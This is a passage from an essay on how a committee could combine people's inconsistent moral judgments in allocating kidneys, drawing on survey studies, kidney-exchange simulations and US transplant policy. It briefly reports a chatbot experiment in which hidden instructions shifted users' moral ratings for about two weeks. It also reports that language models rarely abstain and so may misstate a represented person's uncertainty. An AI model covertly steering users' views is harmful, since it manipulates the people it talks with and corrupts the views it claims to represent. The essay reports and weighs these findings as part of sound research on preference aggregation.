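A system that learns from choices may also serve some people worse than others. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on some of each participant's answers and tested it on the rest. For participants with unsteady answers and shifting priorities, one common type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than for the steadiest group. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because nobody can perfectly predict a person who wavers. But if a hospital used such models to represent people, the models would be least accurate for those with the least settled views.

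Following a person's latest answers is also risky if the system talks to that person. In the chatbot experiment, hidden instructions to change people's moral ratings had effects that lasted about two weeks. A system that discussed patients with Ruth and then followed her newest answers might be following views that it had given her.

### Sixty people who lean and forty who are nearly certain to choose B

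The choice of rule for interpreting people's inconsistent judgments can also decide a vote. Suppose 60 people choose patient A 55 percent of the time, and 40 people choose patient B 95 percent of the time.

| Group | Usual answer | Average choices for A | Average choices for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | A | 33 | 27 |
| 40 people | B | 2 | 38 |
| Total | A, by 60 to 40 | 35 | 65 |

A wins 60 to 40 if the committee counts each person's usual answer, but B wins 65 to 35 if it counts how often people choose each patient.

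A survey that asks everyone once measures choice frequencies, whether or not its designers intend this. On average, B will win 65 to 35. If the survey asked everyone nine times and counted each person's more frequent answer, B would still win by about 63 to 37, because about 23 of the 60 people who lean toward A would choose B more often by chance. The committee would have to ask each person roughly 90 times before it could expect A to win.

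The fairer result depends partly on why the 60 people waver. If they have fixed rankings and often misapply them, all 60 really favor A, and B wins the frequency count because of their mistakes. If their values shift, about 27 of them sincerely favor B on any given day, and the 65 to 35 result accurately describes what the group thinks that day.

One argument for giving uncertain people less weight is that they seem to have less to lose. Someone who nearly chose B may not mind much if B wins, while someone who almost always chooses B may mind a great deal if it loses. Another argument is that judgments are evidence of the right answer. If people who know the answer choose it reliably, a person whose choices split almost evenly provides very little evidence.

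Steadiness differs from both strength of preference and accuracy, but both arguments depend on treating it as one or the other. A person with only a weak preference might still always favor a patient who would gain twenty years over an otherwise identical patient who would gain nineteen. And all 40 supporters of B could answer steadily while repeating the same mistake.

Giving more weight to people whose answers are steady could also reward dogmatism. The artificial rule that puts the number of a patient's children above everything else is perfectly steady, so it would get as much weight as any person could. Keswani and colleagues found that people who consider more features of the patients tend to give less steady answers, so the committee might penalize people for considering more. Rogowski and John quote a relevant remark by the philosopher John Rawls, that a compelling desire doesn't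 justify its own satisfaction "any more than the strength of a conviction argues for its truth."

Counting frequencies also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the 60 people who lean toward A learned how the committee counted, they could choose A every time and win by 62 to 38. Under a simple majority vote between two patients, nobody gains by pretending to be more certain than she is.

These are good reasons to give everyone an equal vote. But the 40 people still have a reasonable complaint if a group that barely leans toward A overrules them. The committee could address this by letting people abstain, so that the uncertain people decide for themselves whether their leaning is strong enough to act on. If more than 20 of the 60 abstained and the rest voted for A, B would win.

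### Who is entitled to a say

The example so far assumes that these 100 people are the right ones to ask. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) faced the question of whom to ask in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them trade donors. A computer program looks for the trades that give kidneys to as many patients as possible. When several sets of trades tie for the largest number, the program needs a way to choose between them.

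Freedman and colleagues wanted to break these ties using the public's moral judgments. They first asked 100 people online which characteristics of patients an allocation policy should and shouldn't consider. Eighty said it should consider age, 53 named health-related behavior such as drinking, 44 named general health, and only 18 named dependents. Another 289 people then compared eight types of patient who differed in age, past drinking and whether they had skin cancer in remission.

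When a comparison included a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank, participants chose that patient 94 percent of the time. They chose a 70-year-old with the same health and drinking habits only 56 percent of the time, and a 70-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer 6 percent of the time. The researchers turned these choices into a score for each type of patient and used the scores to break ties in a simulated exchange.

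The program matched about 62 percent of pairs whether or not it used the scores. But when it used them, it matched the most popular type of patient nearly twice as often as the least popular. Almost all of the effect was on pairs whose blood types made them hard to match, such as those in which the patient had type O blood. Participants had said nothing about blood type, yet it largely determined who would gain or lose from their judgments.

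The order of the scores mattered much more than their exact values. When the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, the results barely changed. This is reassuring, because how often people choose a patient is a poor measure of how much more that patient's life matters. Small errors in the scores would also do little harm as long as they didn't change the ranking.

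Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their scores in a real kidney exchange. Their participants were online workers with an average age of 37, and none was older than 70, so few were the same age as the 70-year-old patients they judged. The researchers would involve patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff, but they leave open the right mix.

Experts have an obvious role in questions of fact, such as the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. But Freedman and colleagues note that medical training doesn't seem especially helpful for judging how much it should matter that a patient has small children. A surgeon may therefore deserve no more votes on that question than anyone else.

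It can be hard to tell whether people disagree about facts or values. Christiansen and Hallsson examine cases in which the public fears a technology that scientists consider safe. One theory treats such fears as errors of reasoning, another treats them as part of people's values, and how policymakers should respond depends on which is right. The same problem arises when people give heavy drinkers low priority for transplants. Their reason may be that drinkers do badly after a transplant, and doctors can tell them whether this is true. But if they think that drinkers are responsible for their illness, medical evidence alone won't settle the matter.

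The people a policy affects also have a strong claim to be heard, because they suffer when it goes wrong and may understand it best. But patients benefit from rules that favor people like themselves. Their answers may also understate their claims. Rogowski and John point out that deprived people sometimes get used to untreated problems, such as tooth pain, and stop expecting the care that others receive.

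No choice of voters guarantees a just result. Rogowski and John argue that a judgment can be popular without being justified, for example if it discriminates against disabled people. They suggest using surveys to find rules that everyone the health system covers could accept, rather than to add up what people want. By this test, some priority for younger patients might be acceptable, because everyone has been young and most people hope to grow old. Disabled people would find it much harder to accept a rule that systematically gave them lower priority.

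This approach protects minorities better than a majority vote, but if everyone must actually agree, any group can block a rule. If it is enough that everyone could reasonably agree, somebody has to judge what is reasonable, and people may disagree about that as much as they did about the patients.

The United States has tried to combine public and expert judgment in allocating organs from deceased donors. The national transplant network, OPTN, has been developing a system that would score each patient on many characteristics. Weimer lists five goals for this system, including preventing deaths on the waiting list, improving long-term survival and helping patients who are hard to match. In early 2022, the network asked the wider transplant community to rank the characteristics it might use for kidneys. Its committee worked separately on turning each characteristic into points (OPTN 2022).

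HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, later told it to pause related work on the new system. According to HRSA's *A Year in Review*, the agency had reviewed cases in which organs were allocated out of sequence and found a need for more consistency and transparency. The pause is a reminder that the public's say in the rules matters less if hospitals and organ agencies don't follow them, though it was not a judgment on the public's rankings.

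### Procedures that keep uncertainty visible

A single ranking hides how much people disagree. In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) later tried to let that disagreement affect the exchange's results. She used the earlier survey to estimate how the weights on age, drinking and cancer vary across the population. Each time a new pair enters the simulated exchange, the program draws a set of weights at random from this range and uses it to rank the possible recipients of that donor's kidney. It still arranges as many transplants as possible.

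With fixed scores, the program always ranks a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank above one who drank heavily, although some participants chose the heavy drinker. With random draws, the heavy drinker sometimes comes first. Freedman reports that with random draws, recipients ranked higher on average in the sampled preferences than they did with fixed scores or no scores, and the number of matches did not fall. This comparison favors her method by design, because it judges matches by the same sampled preferences that the method uses to choose them.

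Even with random draws, we still have to decide how to read people's answers. In the example with 100 people, drawing one person gives A a 60 percent chance if we follow that person's usual answer, but a 35 percent chance if we follow a single answer.

Letting people abstain is simpler. If many people abstain on a comparison, the committee learns that it is difficult and can hold a lottery or discuss it further. But the number who abstain depends heavily on the instructions, and people may abstain because they dislike responsibility rather than because they are undecided. An AI system would also need to abstain when the person it represents is undecided. Dickerson and colleagues found that language models rarely chose a coin toss when they could, so a model representing Ruth might cast a firm vote where she would hesitate.

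People's reasons can show whether an answer came from an oversight or from their values. The committee can safely ignore Ruth's choice of B if she explains that she overlooked A's elderly parent, but not if she says that B's extra ten years seemed more important that day. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend asking people to explain the values behind their choices and to comment on what they want an AI system to do. This takes more time than collecting choices alone, and people's explanations are not always accurate. Reasons are most useful when they lead to a check, such as asking Ruth the question again with the parent at the top of the list.

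In a discussion, other people can challenge those reasons. Rogowski and John would have representatives of everyone concerned agree on the criteria for a decision and how much each criterion should count. A survey would then test whether the wider population finds the results acceptable. This reverses the usual order, in which researchers survey the public first and experts then decide what to do with the answers.

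Discussion can raise facts and arguments that a survey misses, but it may not produce agreement. In the German experiment on fairness, people who reflected on what was morally right made more varied choices. Groups can also agree because confident members dominate or doubtful ones keep quiet, which would hide the uncertainty the procedure was supposed to reveal. Recording private votes before and after discussion, along with the reasons of those who still disagree, would make this easier to notice.

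A committee that remains uncertain can make its decision easier to change. AOPO, which represents American organ procurement organizations, supports the proposed scoring system partly because the network could adjust the weights over time. A committee could set a date for reviewing its rule, and make it sooner if the vote was close or many people passed. But if it changed the rule whenever opinion shifted, it would treat similar patients differently depending on when they needed a kidney.

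If the committee later changes its rule, surgeons can't take back a kidney they have already transplanted and give it to another patient. Patients who lose under the first version of the rule may not live to benefit from the second. When the committee can't tell which of two patients has the stronger claim, a lottery would at least give both a chance while the committee keeps looking for a better rule.
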